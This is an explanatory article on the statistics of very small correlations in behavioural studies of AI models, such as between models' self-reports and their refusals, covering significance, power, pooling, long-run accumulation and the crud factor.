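# Interpreting very small correlations in behavioural studies of AI models

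## What a very small correlation is and how studies of AI models produce one

A correlation is a number between -1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight line. Researchers who study the behaviour of AI models use it to find out whether something easy to measure, such as a model's answers to a questionnaire about itself, predicts something harder to measure, such as how the model responds to a doubtful request. The correlation is often very small, around .10 or less in either direction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the self-descriptions of 25 large language models with human ratings of their writing and found an average correlation of .09. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models a standard human personality questionnaire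 and a set of behavioural tests. On three of the tests, the strongest correlation between any trait and behaviour was .06 or .07.

A very small correlation can be highly statistically significant and still be useless for choosing between two models. It can also be non-significant in a study too small to detect correlations weaker than .40. Which of these applies depends on how many observations the study has and where they come from.

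### From a self-rating to a correlation

In an invented example, a model rates itself from 1 to 5 on the statement "I tend to be cautious". Researchers then send it a large set of ambiguous requests and record the share it declines. The self-rating is the predictor and the refusal rate is the outcome. They repeat this with other models, or with the same model under other settings, to get more pairs of numbers.

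The correlation, r, is based on how far each number is from its average, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread). The two distances in each pair are multiplied, and r is the average of these products. Pairs with both numbers above average, or both below, raise r, and mixed pairs lower it. When r is near zero, these effects almost cancel. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw values. Because r measures only straight-line patterns, it could be near zero even if the boldest and the most timid self-raters both refused much more than those in between.

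The slope expresses the same association in the original units of measurement. It equals r times the standard deviation of the outcome, divided by that of the predictor. Suppose self-ratings have a standard deviation of half a point and refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An r of .05 then means one extra percentage point of refusals for each extra point of self-rated caution, and an r of .40 means eight. If a study includes only models that rate themselves close to 4, r will shrink even if the slope stays the same. *Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, explains that two studies can find the same raw difference but report different standardised effect sizes because one sample varied more.

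Squaring r gives the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor accounts for, which at r = .05 is a quarter of one percent. Most people find that hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a plainer translation: draw two individuals at random and ask how often the one who is higher on the first measure is also higher on the second. For normally distributed measures the probability is

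1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, illustrates it with Karl Pearson's old data on the heights of fathers and sons, where r was .40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

At r = .05 the figure is 51.6%. Someone who used self-rated caution to pick the more cautious of two models would choose correctly between 51 and 52 times in a hundred, where a coin would manage 50. (Ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, so for questionnaire data the formula is an approximation.)

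| r | Variance accounted for | Chance of correct ordering | Independent observations for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 0.01% | 50.3% | about 78,500 |
| .05 | 0.25% | 51.6% | about 3,140 |
| .10 | 1% | 53.2% | about 780 |
| .20 | 4% | 56.4% | about 194 |
| .40 | 16% | 63.1% | about 47 |

### Why large studies find tiny correlations significant

An r calculated from any finite set of pairs will differ somewhat from the value a much larger set would give. For tests of AI models, it isn't obvious what that larger set is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating the test questions as a random sample from a vast unseen pool of possible questions, so that the quantity of interest is the result over the whole pool.

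The standard error measures how far r typically falls from the true correlation. For n independent pairs it is about 1/√(n-3). Strictly, this is the standard error of Fisher's z, a transformation of r that is nearly equal to r when r is small. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. For an r of .05, the interval runs from .03 to .07 with 10,000 independent pairs and from about -.35 to .44 with 25.

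The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no association. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 5%, which happens when r is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. At n = 10,000 that threshold is about .02, so an r of .05 is well above it. At n = 25 the threshold is about .40, so the same r is not significant, even though the correlation is equally strong.

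*Effect Sizes* uses an experiment by Facebook to show how small a statistically significant effect can be in a large sample. The company reduced the number of positive posts in some users' feeds and counted the words those users then wrote. Across about 310,000 people, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, with p below .001. The difference is 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about .01.

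Studies of AI models can reach comparable sizes without recruiting participants. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) uses four sample sizes in one analysis. It scores how accurately a model identifies the specific warning signs in a malicious software package, then correlates that score with parameter count (a measure of model size) over 12 models, context width (how much text a model can take in at once) over 13 models, code complexity over 370 packages, and temperature (a setting for how random the output is) over 50,892 responses. If every observation is independent, a correlation is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds, in either direction, roughly .55 with 12 or 13 models, about .10 with 370 packages, and about .009 with 50,892 responses. The study therefore gives effect size priority over the p-value and classes any rank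 correlation below .10 as negligible.

Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size will produce a significant result when an association of a given strength exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires about (2.8/z)² + 3 independent observations, where z is the Fisher transformation of the correlation r to be detected. Detecting r = .05 takes about 3,140 observations, and detecting a correlation half that size takes about four times as many.

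If the true correlation were .10, a study with 25 models would find a significant result only about 8% of the time, so a nonsignificant result is hardly evidence of anything. A significant one would overstate the correlation at least fourfold, because only correlations of about .40 or more reach significance in a study that small. Reading only the significant results from small studies therefore makes correlations seem larger than they are. Reading only the p-values from huge studies can make tiny correlations seem important.

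### What a typical dataset contains

Most of these studies cross several factors: models, tasks, prompts (the wordings or instructions the model receives) and repeated runs. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then behavioural tests adapted from psychology. In one test, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. The study ran every item three times with each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation) and three temperatures, which gave 27 outputs per item from each model.

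Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours specific to language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to each of 25 models 30 times. Together with a standard human inventory, these items produced about 258,000 responses. To measure behaviour, he collected 2,500 answers to open-ended prompts, and 151 people gave 906 ratings of a subset of 300 answers. His main test averages these data into one self-report score and one behaviour score per model, so it computes each correlation from 25 pairs.

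The data are lopsided, with many responses from few models, because responses are much easier to add. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) notes that extra model responses cost almost nothing, while human studies have to pay for every participant. In its example, a study of 100 people has about a 52% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many observations would raise that above 99.9%. Researchers can't increase the number of models in the same way, because they can test only those that developers have released. Many of these are closely related. In the Contreras sample, four developers contributed several sizes of the same model family.

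The gain in power also depends on each new row adding new information. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) calls it pseudoreplication to treat one model's many answers as if they came from independent participants. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway models' judgments, adjusts its 8,387 observations to an effective sample size of about 870.

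Papers usually summarise all this in a single pooled correlation, one estimate over several models, tasks or runs. "Pooled" can refer to at least three procedures. An analyst can put every row into one table and compute one r. Contreras averages within each model first, then correlates the averages across models and takes the mean over his five traits. Kocielnik and colleagues compute the correlations first, one r for each combination of model, task and questionnaire scale, over about 54 settings of the same model. They then convert each r to Fisher's z, average the results with more weight on the more precise ones, and convert back.

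In the main analysis, the questionnaire covered intentions and attitudes towards the specific behaviour under test, and was given in the same conversation as the test. The average of 77 correlations was .25, with a 95% interval from .22 to .28. One would expect an interval that narrow from about 4,000 independent rows. The findings were also checked with intervals that resample whole models. Individual models ranged from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku down to -.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the pooled figure describes neither. Similarly, a pooled figure near zero may be the average of weak associations everywhere, or of strong associations in opposite directions.

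Pooling the results from all models in one table can also shrink r for arithmetic reasons. If the cautious model gives one self-rating but its behaviour is scored on hundreds of tasks, the same self-rating appears in each of its rows and cannot explain any of the variation between tasks. Self-ratings can then explain only the differences between models' average scores. If those differences make up 4% of the variance in the scores, even self-ratings that match the averages perfectly have a row-level correlation of only .20, the square root of .04.

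The Contreras data show something similar for the trait he calls verbosity, which covers preambles, disclaimers and unrequested offers. Across 25 model averages, the correlation was .40, with an interval from -.18 to .70, so it was not significant. Across the 906 individual ratings behind those averages, the standardised slope was only .08, but it was significant (p = .011) under one of the three methods he tried. Anyone who saw only the .08 would probably classify the correlation for verbosity as very small.

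### Three readings of a weak correlation

Suppose a study reports r = .05 between self-rated caution and refusals, from many thousands of rows. The link may be real but small. In that case, self-rated caution would help slightly in predicting refusals, and a study of new models and new requests should find roughly the same correlation.

The correlation may instead come from a third variable. If a confounder correlates with the predictor at a and with the outcome at b, and nothing else connects the predictor and outcome, the correlation between them is a times b. If a and b are both about .22, the result is .05. Model size could be the confounder if larger models both described themselves as slightly more cautious and refused slightly more often. When the predictor also varies by task, as a model's stated confidence does, task difficulty is an obvious candidate. A tiny p-value doesn't rule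 out confounding, because it is evidence only against chance.

Confounders can be far stronger than that. *Effect Sizes* describes a study in which judges' rate of favourable parole decisions fell from about 65% to almost zero before each break, an effect so large that hunger or fatigue could hardly explain it. Later researchers found that the order of the cases was not random. Most confounders are harder to notice, and a correlation of .05 produced by one will not look implausible.

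The remaining possibility is that poor measurement is obscuring a stronger link. Random error in either measure pulls r towards zero. The expected correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (the share of each measure's variation that is not random error). Researchers often explain weak results this way, but one can calculate how much error the explanation requires. For a true correlation of .40 to appear as .05, both measures would need reliabilities of about .125, meaning that seven-eighths of their variation was noise. A single answer to a single question might be that unreliable, but an average over 30 runs and a dozen or more items should not be.

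Contreras tested this explanation. His self-report scores were highly reliable, and the averaged human ratings had reliabilities between .31 and .62, which are low but sufficient for correlations of up to .55 to .78 to show, depending on the trait. Correcting for the error in both measures raised the correlation for verbosity from .40 to .71, while those for the other four traits stayed between -.18 and .26. Guardedness, his name for refusing and hedging, had the most reliable behavioural ratings of the five traits, but its correlation with self-report was -.14 before correction and -.18 after. The corrected values are very uncertain with 25 models, but poor measurement of behaviour does not seem to be the reason for the weak correlation for guardedness.

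### Two disputes

People who agree that a correlation of .05 is real can still disagree about whether it matters. The study of malicious packages dismisses correlations below .10. *Effect Sizes* rejects verbal labels tied to fixed cut-offs, because a difference of 0.1 standard deviations may matter a great deal if it is a reliable fall in suicides and not at all if nobody can notice it. This leaves open whether researchers must show that a tiny association is important or readers who doubt it must show that it isn't.

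The other dispute is about models' self-reports. Han and colleagues found that only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and that 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, where chance would give 50%. Contreras takes the weak correlations to mean that what current models report about themselves is largely decoupled from what they do. Kocielnik and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the 2025 study, attribute the weak correlations partly to the questions. In their data, broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, while questions about the specific behaviour, asked in the same conversation, had an average correlation of .40 with it, excluding a test of implicit bias.

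## The case that small correlations can matter

Psychologists have long argued about weak correlations between questionnaires and behaviour. In 1968 Walter Mischel put the upper limit for predicting behaviour from personality traits at about .30, and complained that a correlation of that size accounts for less than 10% of the variance. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) reject judging correlations by the variance they explain. They argue that even an r of .05 can have important consequences if the estimate is sound and the effects accumulate.

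### Benchmarks instead of labels

The statistician Jacob Cohen called a correlation of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large, and many researchers still use his labels. Funder and Ozer call them nonsensical, because a correlation can be small only compared with something else or for a particular purpose. Cohen offered the labels for cases where no better basis was available, and reportedly told friends later that he regretted them.

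Funder and Ozer prefer to compare a new correlation with effects people already know. The correlation between taking an antihistamine and relief from a runny nose is about .11. For ibuprofen and pain relief it is .14, and for height and weight among American adults it is .44. In 1983 they calculated r for three sets of classic experiments, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, and got values from .36 to .42, about the same as the supposed ceiling for personality traits. They also cite a review of 708 averaged correlations from social and personality psychology, where the mean was .19 and a quarter were .11 or lower.

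They use comparisons like these to propose a new scale. An r of .05 is very small for explaining a single event but may be consequential "in the not-very long run". An r of .10 is still small for a single event, .20 is medium and of some use even in the short run, and .30 is large. They suspect that a correlation of .40 or more in psychology is usually a gross overestimate.

These benchmarks all come from studies of people, medicines and the like. An r of .05 between a model's self-report and its refusals might be typical for studies of AI models or unusually weak, and a comparison with antihistamines doesn't show which. *Effect sizes and what to make of them* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2024) proposes using either benchmarks fitted to their context or none.

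The scale also applies only to correlations that a study has estimated well. Funder and Ozer calculate that a 95% confidence interval around .05 excludes zero only with about 1,500 observations or more, which is about half the number needed for 80% power. They add that an artefact can more easily explain all of a small effect than all of a large one. An experimenter's expectations, for instance, might produce a correlation of .08. So a study must meet a higher standard than usual to justify taking a small correlation seriously, and 50,000 responses from a dozen models don't automatically meet it.

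### The objection to squaring r

Squaring a small correlation makes it look negligible. Funder and Ozer think the squared figure is misleading, and they borrow an example to show why. A player tosses a nickel and a dime, and wins 5 cents if the nickel lands heads and 10 cents if the dime does. Over the four equally likely results, the nickel's toss correlates .447 with the total payoff and the dime's .894. Squared, these become 20% and 80% of the variance, which suggests the dime matters four times as much as the nickel. The unsquared correlations differ by a factor of two, as do the coins' values.

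The same holds for the invented example of refusals. A self-rating with an r of .40 has eight times the effect of one with an r of .05, but accounts for 64 times the variance. Eight is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know how much refusals will change.

The squared correlation, r², is still the right measure for working out how much variance a predictor leaves unexplained, because the variances of independent causes add up to the total and correlations don't. At r = .05, the predictor leaves 99.75% of the variance unexplained. Funder and Ozer are right that this doesn't make the effect unimportant, but predictions of individual responses will be wrong nearly as often with the predictor as without it.

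### Many causes, each with a small share

If a behaviour has many causes, most of them must have small correlations with it. Suppose 100 independent causes of equal strength completely determined whether a model refuses a request. Each would account for 1% of the variance and so have a correlation of .10. With 400 causes, each would have a correlation of .05. Funder and Ozer make the point informally, saying that the variation is limited but every researcher at a conference expects to explain a large share of it. Götz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022, comparing this to genetics, where a great many variants each contribute a little to a trait such as height.

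A model's refusal can depend on the topic, the wording, the system prompt, the temperature and the earlier messages, as well as on what the model learned in training. A researcher who varies one of these and finds a correlation of .05 with refusals may have found a real cause.

However, the argument only explains why a real cause of refusals may have a small correlation with them. Variables that don't influence refusals also tend to have small correlations with them, because of chance or confounding. *Not all effects are indispensable*, a reply to Götz and colleagues, therefore calls for checkable reasoning about whether each effect matters.

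The argument also fits self-reports rather badly. Self-rated caution is supposed to summarise the model's general tendency to refuse, and a good summary should predict refusal much better than one of 400 causes does. This may be hard to see from single responses, though, so the argument about the long run is relevant here.

### How a correlation grows over many occasions

The long-run argument goes back to *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985), which used baseball as its example. Major league batters get a hit in roughly 27% of their at-bats, or official attempts. Their long-run averages have a standard deviation of only about 2.5 percentage points. From these figures, Abelson calculated that differences in skill explain about a third of one percent of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit in one at-bat, equivalent to a correlation of .056. He then asked people in Yale's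 psychology department to guess the percentage. The median of 61 guesses was 25%, about 75 times too high.

Their intuition that skill matters was still right, because a regular player has about 550 at-bats in a season, and small effects add up over that many. Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to personality. If agreeableness had a correlation of .05 with the success of a single conversation, a student with 20 conversations a day would need less than a month to reach 550. A popular chatbot would have that many conversations almost at once.

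To calculate the size of the gain, suppose a predictor has a correlation of r with each of k outcomes, such as a model's responses to k different requests, and the outcomes have an average correlation of c with one another. For simplicity, let every measure have a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance of two measures (their correlation times both standard deviations) equals their correlation.

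Covariances add, so the predictor's covariance with the sum of the outcomes is kr. The variance of a sum equals all the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them, as *Composite Scores*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, explains. Here there are k variances of 1 and k(k-1) covariances that average c. Dividing kr by the square root of this total gives the correlation between the predictor and the sum:

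r√k / √(1 + (k-1)c)

*R/composites.R*, part of a meta-analysis software package, contains an equivalent formula for the correlation between a composite and an outside variable. The correlation grows as outcomes are combined because the parts related to the predictor add up, while unrelated influences partly cancel.

How far it grows depends on c. If the outcomes have nothing in common except the predictor, c equals r squared, or .0025 for r = .05. If other influences also push the outcomes in the same direction, c is higher. These are the results for r = .05:

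| Number of outcomes (k) | c = .0025 | c = .05 | c = .20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .05 | .05 | .05 |
| 20 | .22 | .16 | .10 |
| 100 | .45 | .20 | .11 |
| 400 | .71 | .22 | .11 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .22 | .11 |

If 400 outcomes each correlate at .05 with a predictor and share nothing else, their sum correlates with it at .71, which most people would call strong. But if the average correlation between outcomes is just .05, the sum correlates with the predictor at .22, and adding more outcomes hardly raises that.

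### Where the growth stops

As k increases, the correlation approaches r/√c, which is the correlation between the predictor and an individual's long-run average. In baseball the limit is 1, because Abelson's measure of skill is the long-run batting average itself. In *At Variance*, an unpublished draft reply from 1986, the biostatistician James Hanley calculated that a player's share of hits in 400 random at-bats has a correlation of .74 with the player's true average, close to the .71 in the table.

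A self-report is a different kind of predictor, because a model's refusal rate depends on many things that its self-ratings may not reflect, such as its developer's policies or the examples in its training data. These factors make one model's responses resemble one another, which raises c above r squared. If differences between models account for 4% of the variance in refusals, c is about .04 and an r of .05 can grow to .25 at most. That would be a useful improvement, but far smaller than the one in baseball.

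*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* criticises Abelson's example on these grounds. It argues that psychological research is unlikely to meet his assumptions and that small departures from them can greatly change the long-run result, even when no process such as habituation counteracts the effect. In the table, for example, raising c from .0025 to .05 cuts the correlation over 400 outcomes by more than two-thirds.

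The long-run correlation can be smaller than the correlation on a single occasion. The formula never gives this result when r is the same on every occasion, but r may change. Suppose a predictor has a correlation of .05 with a model's first response and none with the next 99, and the responses are unrelated to one another. Its correlation with the total is then .005. Something like this might happen if a persona instruction (a description of the character the model should play) affected the start of a conversation and then lost its influence.

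Funder and Ozer accept that effects may level off, stop or reverse, but argue that the consequences can build up even when the effect itself doesn't. In their example, work leaves someone tired enough each evening to be slightly more short-tempered at home. The tiredness is gone by morning, but after two years the quarrels may have damaged the marriage. A model without memory between conversations is in some ways a simpler case, because it cannot adapt from one to the next. However, its developer can replace it, and a correlation measured on the old version may not hold for the new one.

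Sauer and Drummond (2020), in *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, agree that small effects can matter cumulatively. But they say preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data) is needed, and they caution that a finding supports conclusions only about conditions reasonably like those in which researchers obtained it. A correlation from one-message test requests may not hold in week-long tasks with tools, so multiplying it by the number of such tasks would be a guess.

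The other caution is about construct validity, or whether a measure captures what its name suggests. Adding up outcomes reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a model refuses mainly when a request contains alarming words. Its total number of refusals over 400 requests is then a very precise measure of its sensitivity to alarming words, and a predictor that correlates with this total at .71 may still be a poor guide to whether the model avoids harm.

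Whether the long-run argument applies to a published correlation also depends on what the researchers correlated. Abelson warned that no improvement can be expected for variables that are not episodic, such as summary measures of personality traits. In a correlation between averages, the averaging has already produced most of the gain. Contreras's mean correlation of .09 is between averages, so it cannot grow to .71 over the next 400 conversations, though more ratings would reduce the remaining noise and might raise it somewhat. The argument has much more force for a correlation computed from individual responses. Consistent with this, the association in Contreras's verbosity data was much weaker across single ratings than across model averages.

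Hanley therefore advised researchers to "cumulate first", by observing each individual often enough to see the differences clearly, and only then try to explain them. Collecting many responses from an AI model usually costs little. A researcher who suspects that an r of .05 hides a strong long-run association can collect 400 responses per model and compute the correlation using each model's totals.

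### Rare behaviour

A correlation can also look small because the behaviour is rare. Funder and Ozer recommend a display that shows r as the percentage of cases with the outcome in each of two equal groups, assuming that half of all cases have it. The percentage in the higher group is 50 plus 50 times r. An r of .30 becomes 65% against 35%, and .05 becomes 52.5% against 47.5%.

Most harmful acts by AI models are presumably much rarer than one in two. For a behaviour that occurs in a share p of all cases, the difference between two equal groups is

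2r√(p(1-p))

In an invented example, half of a large set of conversations come from settings where a model describes itself as bold, and half from settings where it describes itself as cautious. Harmful acts occur in 1% of all conversations, and r is .05. The two halves then differ by about one percentage point, with rates of about 1.5% and 0.5%. The bold half has about three times as many harmful acts, even though r is the same as in the comparison of 52.5% with 47.5%.

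Medicine has examples of small correlations that matter. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* describes an analysis in which aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but explained only 0.11% of the variance, a correlation of about .03. In Hanley's hypothetical example, 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer. If the two groups are equal in size, smoking explains only 3.4% of the variance in who gets the disease.

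When an act is very rare, even the largest possible correlation may be tiny. If every harmful act fell in the bold half of the conversations, the correlation would be √(p/(1-p)), where p is the proportion of conversations with a harmful act. That is .10 when p is 1% and .03 when p is 0.1%. Someone who dismissed every correlation below .10 would therefore dismiss boldness as a predictor of the rarer acts even if all of them fell in the bold half.

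Suppose a developer can review only half of its conversations, and 1% of all conversations contain a harmful act. If boldness correlates with harmful acts at r = .05, reviewing the bold half would catch about 75% of those acts, compared with 50% for a random half. Over a million conversations, that is 7,500 acts instead of 5,000. The reviewers would still find nothing wrong in 98.5% of the conversations they read, so boldness would be useless as proof that any particular conversation was harmful.

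Rarity also makes the estimate fragile. Hanley points out that with yes-or-no outcomes, the amount of information depends on the number of cases in the rarer category. If harmful acts occur in 1% of 1,500 conversations, there are about 15 of them, perhaps 11 in one half of the conversations and 4 in the other. If a second grader decided that three of the 11 were harmless, r would drop from about .05 to .03. The 1,500 observations that Funder and Ozer ask for may therefore not be enough, particularly if an automated grader makes occasional mistakes.

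### One choice between two models

Funder and Ozer give an example of how a small effect can matter even in a single decision. A political consultant is choosing between two television advertisements for an audience of 30 million, and experiments have shown that their persuasiveness differs with an r of .05. If about half of the viewers are persuadable, the better advertisement wins over an additional 5% of the audience, or 1.5 million people.

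A developer is in much the same position after testing two system prompts on the same model and finding a correlation of r = .05 between the choice of prompt and refusals of harmful requests. The test compared the two options directly, so the developer knows which one is better, and the total benefit grows with the number of users.

An r of .05 is little help, though, in choosing between two models by their self-ratings, even if the chosen model will talk to 30 million people. The correlation describes a tendency across many models, and these two may not follow it. Choosing by self-rating would select the more cautious model only slightly more often than flipping a coin, and the benefit or harm of that single choice would be present in every conversation.

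If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, choosing the model with the higher self-rating improves the refusal rate by an average of 0.28 points over choosing at random. Across 30 million doubtful requests, that comes to about 85,000 extra refusals, so a buyer who knew nothing else should use the self-ratings. But the average gap between two randomly chosen models would be about 11 points, and nearly half the time the model with the higher self-rating would be the one that refuses less often.

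Abelson saw the same limit in baseball, where a manager's choice of substitute batter explains about a third of one percent of the variance in the result of a single at-bat. But the manager has each player's record, and a buyer of AI models can create a similar record for each model. Hanley worked out how many at-bats it takes to distinguish a player who hits 32% of the time from one who hits 22%. One at-bat each gives no answer 60% of the time, because both players hit or both miss. With 100 each, the chance of picking the wrong player falls to about 5%. The same arithmetic applies to two models that refuse 32% and 22% of doubtful requests, so a buyer could spend an afternoon sending each model 100 of these requests and ignore the self-ratings.

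## The case that a small correlation counts for little until its importance is shown

By February 2022, 48 papers had cited the article in which Götz and colleagues defended small effects, and 31 of them used it to justify an effect's importance. According to *Not all effects are indispensable*, none of the 48 considered any argument that the effect might be unimportant. The paper argues that psychologists used to dismiss small effects too automatically and now risk accepting all of them just as automatically.

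Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that "small" and "large" mean nothing outside a particular context. They don't want researchers to ignore an r of .03 for its size alone, but they want anyone who calls it important to give evidence, or at least reasons that could be proved wrong.

### Accumulation needs evidence

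*Not all effects are indispensable* distinguishes the observed effect, measured in a study, from the generalised effect, which would occur in the setting where people want to apply the result. The long-run argument is that repetition makes the generalised effect larger. But repetition is rarely the only thing that changes outside the study. People may get used to a stimulus, resist it or drift back to their usual state. The population may also differ. Programmes to improve marriages, based on research with middle-class American couples, were tried with poorer couples at eight sites. They helped at one, did harm at another and had no effect at the other six.

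Defenders of the Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure bias, have argued that its small effects add up over time and across people. Primbs and colleagues use this argument as an example of claiming accumulation without giving evidence for it or specifying how it would happen.

With AI models, researchers can easily check whether an effect accumulates over many responses, but finding out how users will react is harder. If a new system prompt makes a model refuse slightly more often, people may learn to rephrase their requests until the refusal rate returns to its old level.

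The same demand applies to sceptics. Someone who calls an observed effect unimportant should say which counteracting mechanisms they expect and why these would outweigh the amplifying ones. Without an argument either way, the importance of an r of .05 is unknown, so there is little basis for acting on it.

### Genes, aspirin and bulletproof vests

Primbs and colleagues agree with Götz and colleagues that psychological phenomena have many causes, but they don't think this makes psychology like genetics. Geneticists have a known, finite set of genes, which they can measure quickly and accurately. Psychologists can't list everything that might influence a behaviour, and their scales are often too coarse to separate a small effect from measurement error. They also lack datasets as large as those geneticists use. Primbs and colleagues therefore take no position on whether the individual causes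 have small effects.

Part of this objection is weaker for AI models, because researchers can vary a prompt at will and collect 50,000 responses. The rest still holds, because nobody has a complete list of what influences a refusal, and it is often unclear what a self-rating measures. A researcher who correlates refusals with self-rated caution on a five-point scale may not know what the rating captures, whereas a geneticist who finds a tiny association at least knows which variant it involves.

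The aspirin example, with its r of about .03, is also a weak comparison for research in psychology, because most people who take aspirin would never have had a heart attack anyway. Primbs and colleagues repeat a comparison with bulletproof vests. Wearing a vest has a large effect on survival among people who get shot, but the correlation across the whole population is tiny because most people never get shot. Psychological studies rarely include many people who couldn't benefit from the treatment. A trial for depression, for example, enrols people who are depressed, so a small effect in that trial can't be explained in the same way.

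In studies of AI models, a correlation can be very small because few conversations give the model an opportunity for the behaviour being measured. Suppose only 1% of conversations give a model access to a tool it could misuse. In those conversations, it misuses the tool 60% of the time in settings where it describes itself as bold and 20% of the time in settings where it describes itself as cautious. If the two settings are equally common, r is .41 among the conversations with the tool and .03 among all conversations. A researcher who finds an r of .03 can therefore recompute it using only the conversations in which the behaviour was possible. If every conversation already offered the opportunity, as in most purpose-built tests, this check cannot reveal a larger effect.

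### Why published effects are a poor yardstick

Götz and colleagues also argue that journals favour large effects, so small ones get overlooked. Primbs and colleagues reply that journals select for low p-values, which inflates the estimates from small studies.

Suppose the true correlation is .05 and many teams each test it with 1,000 independent observations. Only correlations above about .062 will be significant. About 35% of the teams will get one, and their estimates will average .083, two-thirds too high. With 10,000 observations each, nearly every team would get a significant result and the inflation would almost disappear. *Effect Sizes* reports that when researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, they found effects about half the original size on average. The same inflation can occur within a single paper on AI models if researchers test dozens of combinations of trait and task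 and emphasise the strongest correlations.

This inflation is one reason not to judge a correlation by what its field usually finds. Panzarella et al. (2021), in *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude*, examine five proposals for judging correlations this way. The earliest, from 2003, was based on the correlations in 380 studies of psychological assessment and treatment. Those in the bottom third, below .20, counted as small, and those in the top third, above .30, counted as large. Later proposals for other branches of psychology set the cut-off for a large correlation between .30 and .40. If journals publish inflated effects, these cut-offs are too high.

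Panzarella et al. would object to the cut-offs even if the published effects were accurate, because an effect's rank in its field doesn't show what the effect does. They describe a reading programme for schools in poor areas that had a very large measured effect, but a later independent study found that its pupils did worse than the comparison group. Panzarella et al. accept that it is useful to know what a discipline usually finds. But most of the peer-reviewed articles that cited three of the proposals used the cut-offs to interpret their own results.

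If most correlations between models' self-reports and behaviour turned out to be below .05, one of .10 would be large for the field, but ranking two models by their self-reports would still match their order on behaviour only 53% of the time. Primbs and colleagues do recommend comparing an effect with others in the same context, such as rival treatments. For AI models, that would mean comparing self-rated caution with other predictors a buyer could use for the same refusals.

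### Meehl's crud factor

Large samples reduce the inflation, but they make it easier to detect correlations unrelated to the theory being tested. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl called these background correlations the crud factor. He argued that in the social sciences almost everything correlates to some extent with everything else, because the causes of different traits are connected. A large enough study will therefore rule out a correlation of exactly zero, whether or not the theory is true.

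In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) describes a survey of 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. He and his colleague David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables, including the father's occupation, birth order, religion and whether the student liked school. All 105 pairs were significantly related. When they treated each leisure activity and school club as a separate variable, 92% of the 990 pairs were significantly related. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. In another dataset, with about 25,000 patients of each sex, men and women differed significantly on 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire, including "My hands and feet are usually warm enough."

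Chance can't explain so many associations. *Everything Is Correlated*, an online anthology of writings on the subject, includes a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 observations each. Only 0.2% of the correlations exceeded .10. Meehl's counts don't show that the associations are strong, though, because with 57,000 people even a correlation of .01 is significant.

Meehl then asked how often a worthless theory would seem to be right. He supposed that a researcher picks a theory and two measures at random, then pretends that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the measures. He assumed an average correlation of .30 and two groups of 37 people, a typical size in the journals he looked through. The researcher would then have a 64% chance of detecting the difference, and half the time it would be in the predicted direction. So the worthless theory would pass about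 one test in three, rather than the one in twenty that people might expect from the 5% significance level.

Larger samples make this worse. With 10,000 independent observations, an average correlation of .05 is enough for the worthless theory to pass half its tests. More data make the test harder for a theory that predicts a specific number, as a theory in physics may, but easier for one that predicts only that r is above zero. Meehl (1978), in *Sir Karl, Sir Ronald, and the Slow Progress of Soft Psychology*, concludes that tables of significant differences mostly reflect the statistical power of the studies, because the null hypothesis is almost always false.

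The results of Han and colleagues fit this pattern. Far more of their associations were significant than chance would produce, but barely half of the significant ones ran in the direction found in humans. Meehl's random theories would predict the direction about as well. These results don't prove that crud is the cause, however, because treating related responses as independent also makes too many results significant.

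### How large the background is

Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate information about the average size of the crud factor, but he was sure it wasn't negligible. He noted that the clinical scales of the same personality questionnaire typically correlate at .35 to .40, though he knew that their shared format could itself produce correlations. Primbs and colleagues mention a suggestion that the crud factor is as large as .10 in some areas. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* puts the crud factor between 0 and .20 and says such correlations should be interpreted as "nothing but noise". The median of the paper's own 198 correlations between tasks was .13. By any of these estimates, the crud factor could account for a correlation of .05.

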